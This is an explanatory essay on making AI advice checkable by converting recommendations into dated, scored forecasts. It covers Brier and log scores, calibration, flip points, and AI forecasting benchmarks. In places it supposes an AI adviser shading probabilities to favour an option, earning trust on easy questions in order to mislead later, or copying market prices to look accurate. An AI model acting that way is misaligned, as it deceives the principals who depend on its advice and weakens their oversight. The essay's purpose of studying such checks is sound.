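# Converting AI Advice and Judgments into Predictions That Later Resolve

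## What does it take to make advice checkable by prediction?

Converting advice into predictions lets people judge an adviser whose reasoning they cannot check. The adviser, an AI system or a person, recommends an action and states probabilities for dated events that bear on it. Once the dates have passed, someone checks what happened, and a formula grades each probability against the outcome. A meteorologist devised the best-known formula in 1950, psychologists later used it on political experts, and researchers now use it to test large language models. Applying it to advice takes a further step, because a recommendation about what someone should do must first be turned into forecasts of what will happen.

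### Why reading the advice is not enough

The principal, the person or body that receives the advice and decides, can check some of an adviser's work immediately, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs, but can't check a recommendation about strategy or investment this way. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A reviewer's approval of such work is weak evidence that it is right. They argue that training an AI system on human approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument applies to any adviser trained to satisfy its readers.

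Helping people evaluate claims improves their accuracy only somewhat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave non-experts pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate in which two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite sides, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would get 50%. Other participants questioned a single copy, which argued for whichever statement the experimenters had assigned to it, true or false. This is closer to how people ordinarily take advice, and accuracy did not improve (51.25% before, 48.75% after). It is a harsh test, because the adviser had an even chance of defending the false statement and a real one should do better, but participants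 evidently could not tell when it was doing so. Results were mixed when weaker AI models did the judging. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

AI advice may become harder to supervise as advisers improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments with four oversight games, in which every method of supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews other work in which an AI critic beat individual human reviewers, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

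Events are easier to check than arguments. Someone who isn't an engineer can look up whether a payment system stayed online last quarter. Bowkis and colleagues observe that most fields correct their mistakes through some form of checking claims against events. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light was thought to travel, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. This kind of correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology.

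### From a recommendation to a track record

Predictions can be used to check advice because advice already contains them. The forum essay *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* says that "all decisions encode predictions". For example, nobody recommends an expensive project without expecting it to change something. To make that expectation explicit, the adviser gives a forecast along with the recommendation, stating a probability for some event. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), requires an event question to come with a resolution criterion and a date, and leaves out commentary that nobody could score. After the date, a resolver, either a person or a machine, rules on whether the event happened, and this ruling is called the resolution. A formula then grades the forecast. The grades of an adviser's many forecasts make up its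 track record, which the principal consults when the next recommendation arrives.

Suppose a company must either rebuild its payment system or patch it, and its adviser recommends rebuilding. The adviser estimates a 50% chance of meeting a reliability target within a year if the company rebuilds and a 25% chance if it patches. These are conditional forecasts, probabilities of an outcome given a certain action. The company still has to weigh the gain against the extra cost. If meeting the target is worth $4 million, the additional 25 percentage points are worth $1 million, so rebuilding is worthwhile if it costs less than $1 million more than patching. The adviser supplies the probabilities, the company supplies the values and costs, and a decision rule (here, compare expected gain with extra cost) combines them.

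The policy paper *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also recommends conditional forecasts. Its reason is that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because forecasts "do not illuminate how decisions affect outcomes".

A checkable prediction needs a stated probability as much as it needs a date. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on context. A forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can also claim that the event almost happened, or that it still will. If the adviser had written only that a rebuild "should improve reliability", the company would learn almost nothing about the adviser by waiting a year.

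### Two scores under which honesty pays

Under a badly chosen formula, an adviser scores best by reporting something other than what it believes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described the problem at the US Weather Bureau. A forecaster often found it easier to work out how a report would affect the rating than to work out the weather, and was tempted into "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier's remedy was to ask for probabilities and grade them by squared error. Write q for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not:

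Brier score = (q − y)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds the squared error for the event to the squared error for its absence, so his figures are double the ones this formula gives.) The main alternative, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit to Good in 1952, uses logarithms:

Log score = ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not

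Higher scores are better here, and the maximum is zero. Waghmare and Ziegel, among others, reverse the sign, so lower scores are better.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that an adviser gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. The algebra for the Brier score is short. Let p be the probability that the adviser really assigns to the event. If it reports q, its expected score is

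p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so a misreport worsens the adviser's expected score by the square of its distance from the true probability. Suppose the patch's true chance of meeting the target is 25%. An adviser that knows this and reports 25% expects a score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. If it reports 10% to make patching look hopeless, it expects a worse score of 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.21.

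Honest reporting also maximizes the expected log score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score peaks at q = p. In the patch case, the expected score is −0.562 for the honest report and −0.655 for the shaded one.

Some reasonable-looking scoring formulas reward an adviser for misreporting its belief. Kolassa warns in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that replacing the squared distance between q and y with the plain distance has this effect. For the patch, which the adviser believes has a one in four chance of success, the expected distance is 0.25 + 0.5q. This is smallest at q = 0, so the adviser would do best to say that failure is certain.

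The two proper scores, Brier and log, penalize confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after the adviser gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98, barely better than the score of 1 for a 0% forecast. The log score drops from −4.6 for the 1% forecast to minus infinity for the 0% forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel caution that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so a principal should choose the score before seeing anyone's results.

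Properness gives only weak protection against small distortions. Shading 25% down to 20% worsens the expected score by 0.0025, which an adviser with a stake in the rebuild might readily accept. Properness also makes honesty the best strategy only for the expected score, so the guarantee fails if the adviser cares about coming first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who thinks an election is even, picks one winner anyway, and bases every other political forecast on that guess. This forecaster gets excellent scores half the time and is much more likely to top a ranking than a calibrated one.

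A single score is also weak evidence about an adviser. A 50% forecast earns 0.25 whether or not the rebuilt system meets its target. On the patch, the dishonest forecast of 10% scores better than the honest 25% whenever the target is missed, which happens three times in four. The honest adviser's expected lead would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a difference from luck, only after about 130 independent questions like this one.

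### Calibration, and telling likely events from unlikely ones

An adviser is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that when political experts were 90% confident of an event, it happened only about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Knowledge at Wharton).

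A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about the particular case. Brier's paper contains a table of ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.21 in the one-event form above. The forecasts in the table, which did separate wet occasions from dry ones, scored better, at about 0.095. In the payment case, suppose that a quarter of comparable software projects meet their targets. An adviser that answers 25% to every question about such projects would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the same 25% for the rebuild and the patch, so the company would learn nothing about which to choose.

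Forecasts can also be informative but poorly calibrated. In a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell in only half of the cases where forecasters had given it a chance of 80% or more, and in 7% of those where they had given it less than 20%. These forecasters exaggerated, but they could tell wet periods from dry ones, and Brier suggested that they adjust their scale. A principal with enough past forecasts can make that correction itself, but the correction can't extract information from an adviser that always answers 25%.

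The Brier score mixes the two qualities, and Kolassa shows how to separate them when forecasts take only a few values:

Average Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how far the event's frequency in each group of forecasts is from its overall frequency. (Statisticians usually call this term "resolution", which is also the word for the ruling on whether an event happened.) Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens overall, and is highest when it happens half the time. In Kolassa's example of 64 forecasts, the terms are 0.012, 0.061 and 0.249, which give a score of 0.199 after rounding. Most of that score comes from the difficulty of the questions, so comparing two advisers' average scores is fair only if they answered the same questions or equally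 hard ones.

The best evidence on whether a good forecasting record predicts later accuracy comes from people. Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. From 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions and Brier scores as the official measure. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, picked out the top 2% of its forecasters each year and put them in teams together. If their records had been due to luck, their results would have fallen back towards the average the next year, but Tetlock and colleagues report that this did not happen. Past scores therefore helped predict later ones on new questions of much the same kind.

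### Where the move can fail

Advice puts more strain on the method than a tournament does, and the difficulties arise at every step.

- Someone has to choose events that stand for what the recommendation is meant to achieve, and word them so that a stranger could rule on them.
- The AI system may forecast poorly, and tests on past events can flatter it, because, as Paleka and colleagues show, later information leaks into them.
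- A developer that trains a model on whether its predictions came true may get a better forecaster without getting a better adviser.
- If the company rebuilds, nobody learns what patching would have done, so an adviser that shaded the patch to 10% has inflated the apparent benefit of rebuilding from $1 million to $1.6 million and will never pay for it.
- An adviser graded on accuracy has a reason to favour options whose results are easy to predict.
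- Rare events hide bad forecasts: with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance each year, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) notes, it takes 50 years on average for one to occur, and until then forecasters who say roughly 0% have the better record.
- Many outcomes that matter arrive years after the decision, which leaves the principal to rely on early measurements or on tests of the forecaster that need no outcome.
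- Some questions never resolve, and others resolve too late, as when the only conclusive test of whether a powerful AI system is safe would be to deploy it.
- The parties may dispute the ruling, or the adviser may be able to influence it.
- A record built on easy, short-term questions may not carry over to the hard ones, and an adviser could earn trust on the first in order to mislead on the second.

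## How is a recommendation turned into forecasts?

"Rebuild the payment system" is an instruction, so no event can make it true or false. Before anyone can score it, the company and its adviser have to write down the company's alternatives, its goals, and what would count as meeting them.

### From an instruction to a dated question

The first step is to list the options, because a forecast for one option is of little use without forecasts for the others. If rebuilding has a 50% chance of meeting the reliability target, that favours rebuilding when patching has a 25% chance, but counts against it when patching has a 60% chance.

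The company then records its own values, here the $4 million for meeting the target, separately from the adviser's probabilities. Otherwise, an adviser whose forecast fails can claim that some other benefit justified the rebuild all along. Della Penna (2026) gives a similar case in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a study of how to pay AI advisers. A client who wants to migrate a production system states that completion time, reliability, security risk, reversibility and cost matter, and competing providers submit plans and forecasts. Keeping values out of a forecast also makes it useful to people with different goals. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) models a forecaster who can't advise each farmer individually but can give all of them probabilities to apply to their own choices and payoffs.

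"Reliable" then has to be replaced with something that somebody measures. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, recommend a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who sees the future could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would still have to decide what "decline" means. The guidelines suggest several narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

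A question can pass this test and still be useless if nobody collects the data needed to resolve it. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecasting tool gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Its output included a warning that the US does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate. A human forecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording.

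For the payment system, the question about rebuilding might read:

> If the company approves the full rebuild by 31 December 2026, will its payment system be unavailable for no more than 66 minutes in total between 1 October and 31 December 2027 (UTC), according to the monthly reports of its outside monitoring service?

Sixty-six minutes is what a target of 99.95% availability allows in a quarter. The question about patching is identical except for the opening clause.

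That clause refers to approving the rebuild because the company controls approval. If the clause were "if the company completes the rebuild", projects that failed before completion would be left out of the adviser's track record, and rebuilding would look safer than it is. The adviser should also answer as if the company had simply picked the option. Otherwise it might reason that a company that approves a rebuild has probably found its old system in terrible shape, and lower the forecast.

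Most of the remaining work is settling edge cases, such as whether planned maintenance counts as downtime, or whether an outage counts if card payments fail but bank transfers go through. The company could also technically meet the target by sending half its customers to another firm's system, so the criteria should specify which payments count. Metaculus advises question writers to plan for the chosen source ceasing publication, which here might mean falling back on the company's server logs. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that sells AI forecasts, recommends putting the deadline in the question itself so that it isn't lost when the question is copied into a spreadsheet. The guide also warns against paraphrasing criteria, because a summary tends to omit the edge cases that decide close calls.

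Before it decides, the company should record the options and their costs, the $4 million, both forecasts and the full criteria, so that the adviser can't reword its forecast in 2028 to fit the outcome. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once forecasting has opened, because new wording could alter what earlier forecasters were predicting.

### The probability at which the advice flips

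A well-written forecast may still have nothing to do with the recommendation. To find out, the principal can work out how far the forecast would have to move before the recommendation changed. Suppose that rebuilding costs $600,000 more than patching. Write r and s for the chances of meeting the target with a rebuild and with a patch, V for the value of meeting it, and C for the extra cost. Rebuilding is worthwhile if V(r − s) is greater than C, so the advice flips at

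r = s + C/V = 0.25 + 0.6/4 = 0.40

The adviser's 50% is ten points above this flip point. The company should still rebuild if the true chance is 45%, but it should patch if the true chance is 35%. The forecast for patching also has a flip point. With r at 50%, the company should patch if s is above 35%. The company needs to check the two forecasts together, since small errors in both can combine to change the decision. If the true chances were 45% and 31%, neither forecast would have crossed its flip point, but the gap would be only 14 points and patching would be the better choice.

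Suppose the adviser also forecasts an 80% chance that payment volume will grow by a tenth next year. That growth might lower the chance of meeting the target by ten points under either option, to 40% with a rebuild and 15% without one. The gap would still be 25 points, so the company should rebuild however likely growth is. An adviser could build an excellent track record on questions like this without anyone having tested its advice.

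Doctors use the same reasoning. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used the benefits and risks of treatment and the reliability and risks of a test to derive the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should test or treat a patient. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter for clinicians, describes patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung who are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians would start treatment if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. If one adviser put the chance at 30% and another at 60%, a doctor with that threshold would treat the patient either way.

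The flip point shows which forecasts matter, but showing that they were right takes many cases. It would take about 100 comparable rebuilds to distinguish a true success rate of 50% from the flip point of 40% by two standard errors. If the flip point were 25%, about 16 would be enough. Forecasts close to the flip point are therefore the hardest to check, but mistakes about them also cost the least. If the true chance of success were 38%, rebuilding would leave the company only $80,000 worse off in expectation than patching.

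### Letting a machine write the questions

Writing questions this carefully takes time, and a track record needs many of them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions and later resolves them. The researchers work at FutureSearch and were testing their own system.

The system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access used them to propose 14,073 rough questions, and a second set of agents added definitions, dates and sources. The second set of agents were advised to replace an event that is hard to define with a narrower sign of it. For example, they could ask whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, instead of whether the two will go to war. Other agents graded the drafts, and the system kept only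 those with the top grade for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. After it removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine of the original questions.

The system wrote the questions in the autumn of 2025 about events due by the end of December. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the outcome of each question, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, also judged the 131 on which they disagreed. A human expert then checked a random sample of 100.

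| | Found in 100 checked | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that nobody could properly resolve | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1–8.4% |
| Wrong rulings | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6–9.8% |

About 96% of the questions were sound, and about 95% of the rulings were right. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of them. All three unsound questions relied on data that turned out to be unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted its collection. Other experts read 149 of the questions and accepted only 75%. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

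Stronger models did better on the questions, which suggests that the answers depended on more than luck. Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Always forecasting the overall frequency of 29% would have scored about 0.207.

The ruling agents had the most trouble establishing that something had not happened. A lack of news reports is good evidence that the US did not attack Greenland, because an attack would be widely reported. It is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury did not add five names to a sanctions list, and the Gemini agents got that question wrong. An outage at a mid-sized payment company could also go unreported, which is a good reason to name a monitoring service as the source.

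Bosse and colleagues designed the system to test forecasters, and some of their design choices would be wrong for testing advice. Their instructions encourage the agents to change numerical thresholds until the outcome is as uncertain as possible. For the payment system, that might mean changing the threshold from 66 minutes to 200. The new question would test forecasters better, but it would no longer describe the target that the company values at $4 million. Testing advice also requires conditional questions about whether a policy would bring about an outcome, which Bosse and colleagues leave to future work.

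AI systems are much worse at finding informative questions than at writing resolvable ones. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve as probabilities. For each question, the models were given recent news and asked to write a related question that would resolve within a set 30-day window and shed light on the main one. The score measured how far the main question's market price moved around the time the related question resolved. Between 86% and 95% of each model's questions were resolvable. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits of information per question, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The measure is noisy because prices also move for unrelated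 reasons. The newest models weren't tested because their training data might have included the answers.

Small differences in wording had large effects. One main question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. The related question from Claude Opus 4.6 was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the one from DeepSeek-V3.1 was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. When prosecutors brought charges four days later, traders had already absorbed the news, and the price moved by only 0.002.

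Even an informative question can fail the flip-point test. If news sharply changes the odds of meeting the reliability target but changes them equally for both options, it doesn't help the company decide whether to rebuild.

### What stays unconverted

Suppose that both of the adviser's forecasts are exactly right. Its advice could still be bad.

The company might have put the wrong value on meeting the target. If meeting it is worth $2 million instead of $4 million, the flip point rises from 40% to 55%, and the company should patch. No event in 2027 will show which figure was correct, because the figure expresses what the company wants. The Astral Codex Ten essay proposes a similar limit for political advice. An AI system asked how to vote should describe what the country might look like under each candidate and leave the voter to decide which future is better.

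The best option may be missing from the list. Perhaps the company could use an outside payment processor for $300,000 more than patching, with a 60% chance of meeting the target. The expected gain over patching would be $1.1 million, compared with $400,000 for rebuilding. Failing to mention the processor would not worsen the adviser's Brier score.

The framing can also be wrong. If customers are leaving because the checkout page is confusing, even accurate forecasts about a reliability target address the wrong problem. *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) treats framing the problem correctly as part of the analyst's job, alongside the calculations.

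An adviser's reasons can be only partly turned into forecasts. Suppose the adviser recommends rebuilding because an old database causes most of the outages. The rebuilt system might meet its target because traffic fell, and the adviser would score well despite a bad explanation. The company can ask for a separate forecast about the explanation, such as whether engineers will trace at least half of this quarter's downtime to the database. That would test one claim in the argument, but someone would still have to judge whether the conclusion follows from it. Della Penna notes that an adviser's report may also contain caveats, supporting evidence and a breakdown of the task. His proposed system turns each report into a fixed record of claims, assumptions and predictions. Human readers can still see unsupported persuasive language, but the system doesn't treat it as evidence.

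### Advice that converts well, and advice that converts badly

Advice about which experiment to run usually converts well into forecasts. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* provides numbers for a simple medical example. An exercise test for coronary artery disease detects 70% of cases and gives a false positive in 15% of people without the disease. For a patient with a 30% chance of having it, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 67% after a positive result and 13% after a negative one. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is 50% should therefore order the test, since the result will determine whether to treat. For a patient who starts at 90%, the probabilities are 98% and 76%. Most physicians would treat in either case, so an adviser that recommended the test as a guide to treatment would be wrong. Hospitals can check these probabilities because they see many similar patients and can compare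 the results with those of a more definitive test.

Advice about which constitution a country should adopt is hard to convert into forecasts. An adviser could estimate the chance under each draft that the losing side will accept the next three election results. But delegates who agreed on every probability might still disagree about the choice, because some care most about stability and others about regional autonomy, so each group would have its own flip point. The effects would also take decades to appear, and there are few comparable cases for building a track record. The Astral Codex Ten essay makes the related point that developers have tested AI forecasters heavily on questions like who will win the next election, but much less on slow changes to a whole society.

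Narrower parts of the constitution are easier to turn into forecasts. For example, delegates choosing between a simple majority and a two-thirds majority for amendments could ask how many amendments would probably pass within ten years under each rule. They would still have to decide how easy the constitution should be to change.

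## How well do AI systems forecast, and does that skill carry over to advice?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions about public events. Most of them run general language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, inside software that searches for news, splits a question into parts and combines several answers. The models alone were about six months behind these systems in November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. A company that wants advice on its payment system also needs to know whether this accuracy holds on private questions that no crowd has already answered, and whether accurate probabilities lead to good recommendations.

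### Level with the professionals

ForecastBench is a rolling test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, such as the top 2% in the IARPA tournament. Half of its questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on the platform questions, which no AI system had done before. The test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the data can't rule out either equal accuracy or a modest gap.

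*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report by the developers of one AI forecasting system, claimed that the system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2025. It also introduced a test of 1,610 prediction-market questions. But in early 2026, superforecasters still led the Forecasting Research Institute's own leaderboard by 0.017 Brier points, according to the Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

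The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that they answered only once, mostly alone, and without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute also lists the age of the baseline as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The latest AI systems and the 2024 forecasters answered none of the same questions, so their ranking depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

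FutureEval, the AI forecasting benchmark run by Metaculus, avoids both problems because humans and bots answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus matched ten of its Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records, against ten bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. It picked the ten bots by their results on other questions and hid the Pros' forecasts from them. If the bot team gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question probability b and the Pros gave it probability h, the score was

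100 × ln(b/h)

A negative average favours the Pros. The most recent figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December.

| Round | Bot team's average score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.3% less. The 95% interval for spring runs from −4.9 to 2.4, which is consistent with a small lead for either group but not with a gap like the one in 2025.

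A hand-picked team of bots earned these scores. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, and four of the ten Pros each beat every bot. In spring, the best bot that ran a single model on Metaculus's standard prompt came 18th out of 173. A company that asks an ordinary chatbot for a probability is therefore getting a weaker forecast than those behind the headline results.

### Forecasting without a market price

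ForecastBench supplies the current market probability with each question it takes from a prediction platform, so a system could get a respectable score by copying that number without forecasting anything. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, copying the supplied price scores 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, a slightly tougher standard because that price was ten days more recent. Of the 527, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

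*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a preprint from the firm Vaticinus Research (2026), found that leading models added almost nothing to a liquid market's price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Superforecasters added much more in the one human round available. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. The system explained that for one forecast it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

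No prediction market covers whether one company's rebuilt payment system will stay online. Dominus's analysis gives some idea of how well AI systems forecast without a market price. The Institute's baseline models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 on the same questions without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models lacked the search tools of the specialised systems, so a good current adviser should lose less accuracy without a price. The FutureEval results are more encouraging because the bots had to do their own research. A bot that searches the web may still find a market or an expert forecast on the same event, however, while an adviser on the payment system would have only the company's logs and engineers to consult.

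### What a tournament win is worth

In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

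The cup has only about fifty questions, which leaves a lot to luck. The spring bot tournament allows a rough estimate of how much. Its winner averaged 18.9 points per question over 288 questions, with a 95% interval of 3.7 points either way. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so over fifty questions the interval would be

3.7 × √(288/50) ≈ 8.9 points either way

The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, a range too narrow to reliably distinguish first place from tenth with only fifty questions.

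The match between Pros and bots gives a second estimate. Its published interval implies that the difference between the two teams' scores varied by about 18 points (one standard deviation) from question to question. With that much variation, a team that was truly better by two points per question would still lose about 22% of fifty-question matches. The cup is probably noisier still, because individuals' scores vary more than teams' scores and forecasts about the same war or election tend to be right or wrong together. Placings in successive cups are consistent with this much noise. Partway through the summer cup, Astral Codex Ten found two humans and two AI systems from the spring top ten in the top ten again, while a system from the start-up Preseen had dropped from the spring top ten to 40th.

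Trading results seem to offer larger samples, but they come from the firms themselves, and firms whose systems lost money have little reason to announce it. Preseen says one of its founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch claims a 6% gain there since June on an initial $100,000. Even accurate profit figures partly measure speed, because software can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. The Preseen founder told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat his result because his system had already taken the easiest profits.

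### When accurate forecasts lead to bad decisions

Metaculus (2026) says that FutureEval measures "decision-relevant forecasting ability", but the benchmark scores probabilities, not decisions based on them. A forecast can be accurate without being useful. For example, a trader who copies the market price gets a good Brier score but makes no money, because profit comes from being right where the price is wrong.

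The payment system example shows the same thing with two options. The rebuild is worth its extra $600,000 only if it raises the chance of success by at least 15 percentage points. Suppose the true chances are 45% with a rebuild and 33% with a patch, a gap of 12 points, so the company should patch. One adviser estimates 50% and 33%. It is only 5 points off on the rebuild and exactly right on the patch, but its 17-point gap implies that the company should rebuild. Another adviser estimates 25% and 13%. Both estimates are 20 points too low, but the errors cancel because the decision depends only on the difference, so they correctly imply that the company should patch. Over many questions the first adviser would have a much better track record, but following its estimates on this decision would cost the company $120,000 in expected value.

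In most decisions greater accuracy should still help, since an adviser that makes small errors about each option can't be far wrong about the difference between them. The more practical danger is that an AI system won't act on its own forecasts. Stair AI (2026) ran 56 AI agents that bet on Polymarket during the football World Cup and recorded their stated probabilities. Over 103 matches, 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to fit those probabilities. In 24% of bets, the agent bet against the outcome its reasoning most supported.

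The first figure comes from a single tournament in which every agent faced the same results, so a few upsets could have affected many agents at once. The second is hard to interpret because betting on the less likely side can make sense when the odds are generous. Stair AI also sells software for auditing agents' reasoning, and it published the results in a press release. Still, a principal that applies the decision rule itself, as the company does, avoids this failure.

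Firms already sell AI forecasts to inform decisions. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry, and that FutureSearch sees a market in decisions about which medical treatments to fund. Sales are evidence of demand, but showing that the forecasts help clients would require comparing their choices with what they would have chosen without the forecasts.

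### A tilt towards good news

An adviser can also lean consistently towards success or failure. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested for this by asking 16 models about 60 invented situations in two ways. In one version the model estimated the chance of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and in the other it estimated the chance of the corresponding bad outcome. The two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama define

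Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

so a model that gives 60% to passing and 50% to failing has a skew of +10. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic, with average skews from +4.2 to +16.6. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

A skew of ten points could reverse the advice on the payment system. With the patch at 25%, the flip point for the rebuild is 40%. An adviser might give a 45% chance that the rebuild will meet its target and, when asked separately, a 65% chance that it will miss. The second answer implies a 35% chance of meeting it. The company would rebuild on the first answer and patch on the second, so it should ask both ways and treat the decision as unsettled if the answers fall on opposite sides of the flip point.

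Telling GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and asking it to correct for this helped only a little, lowering its average estimate by 3.6 points, about a third of its skew. Supplying a base rate worked much better. When the description stated a probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it and the skew vanished. That comes close to testing only whether the models can read the number, but it suggests giving the adviser the success rate of similar projects before asking about a new one.

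The study measures whether a model contradicts itself. It can't show how far any model was from the truth, because the situations were invented and had no outcomes. It tested plain models, so a forecasting system that checks its answers against each other might do better.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Cho and Koshiyama gave seven models ten situations and asked them to rate how strongly they would recommend acting and how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven had negative skews, between −13 and −69, which the researchers interpreted as caution about acting. Yet all seven were optimistic when they rated the importance of opportunities and risks in the same situations. Ten situations are too few for firm conclusions about any one model. But if the pattern holds, correcting an adviser's probabilities for optimism would leave a separate bias in its recommendations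 that its forecasting record would not reveal.

### Underestimating AI progress

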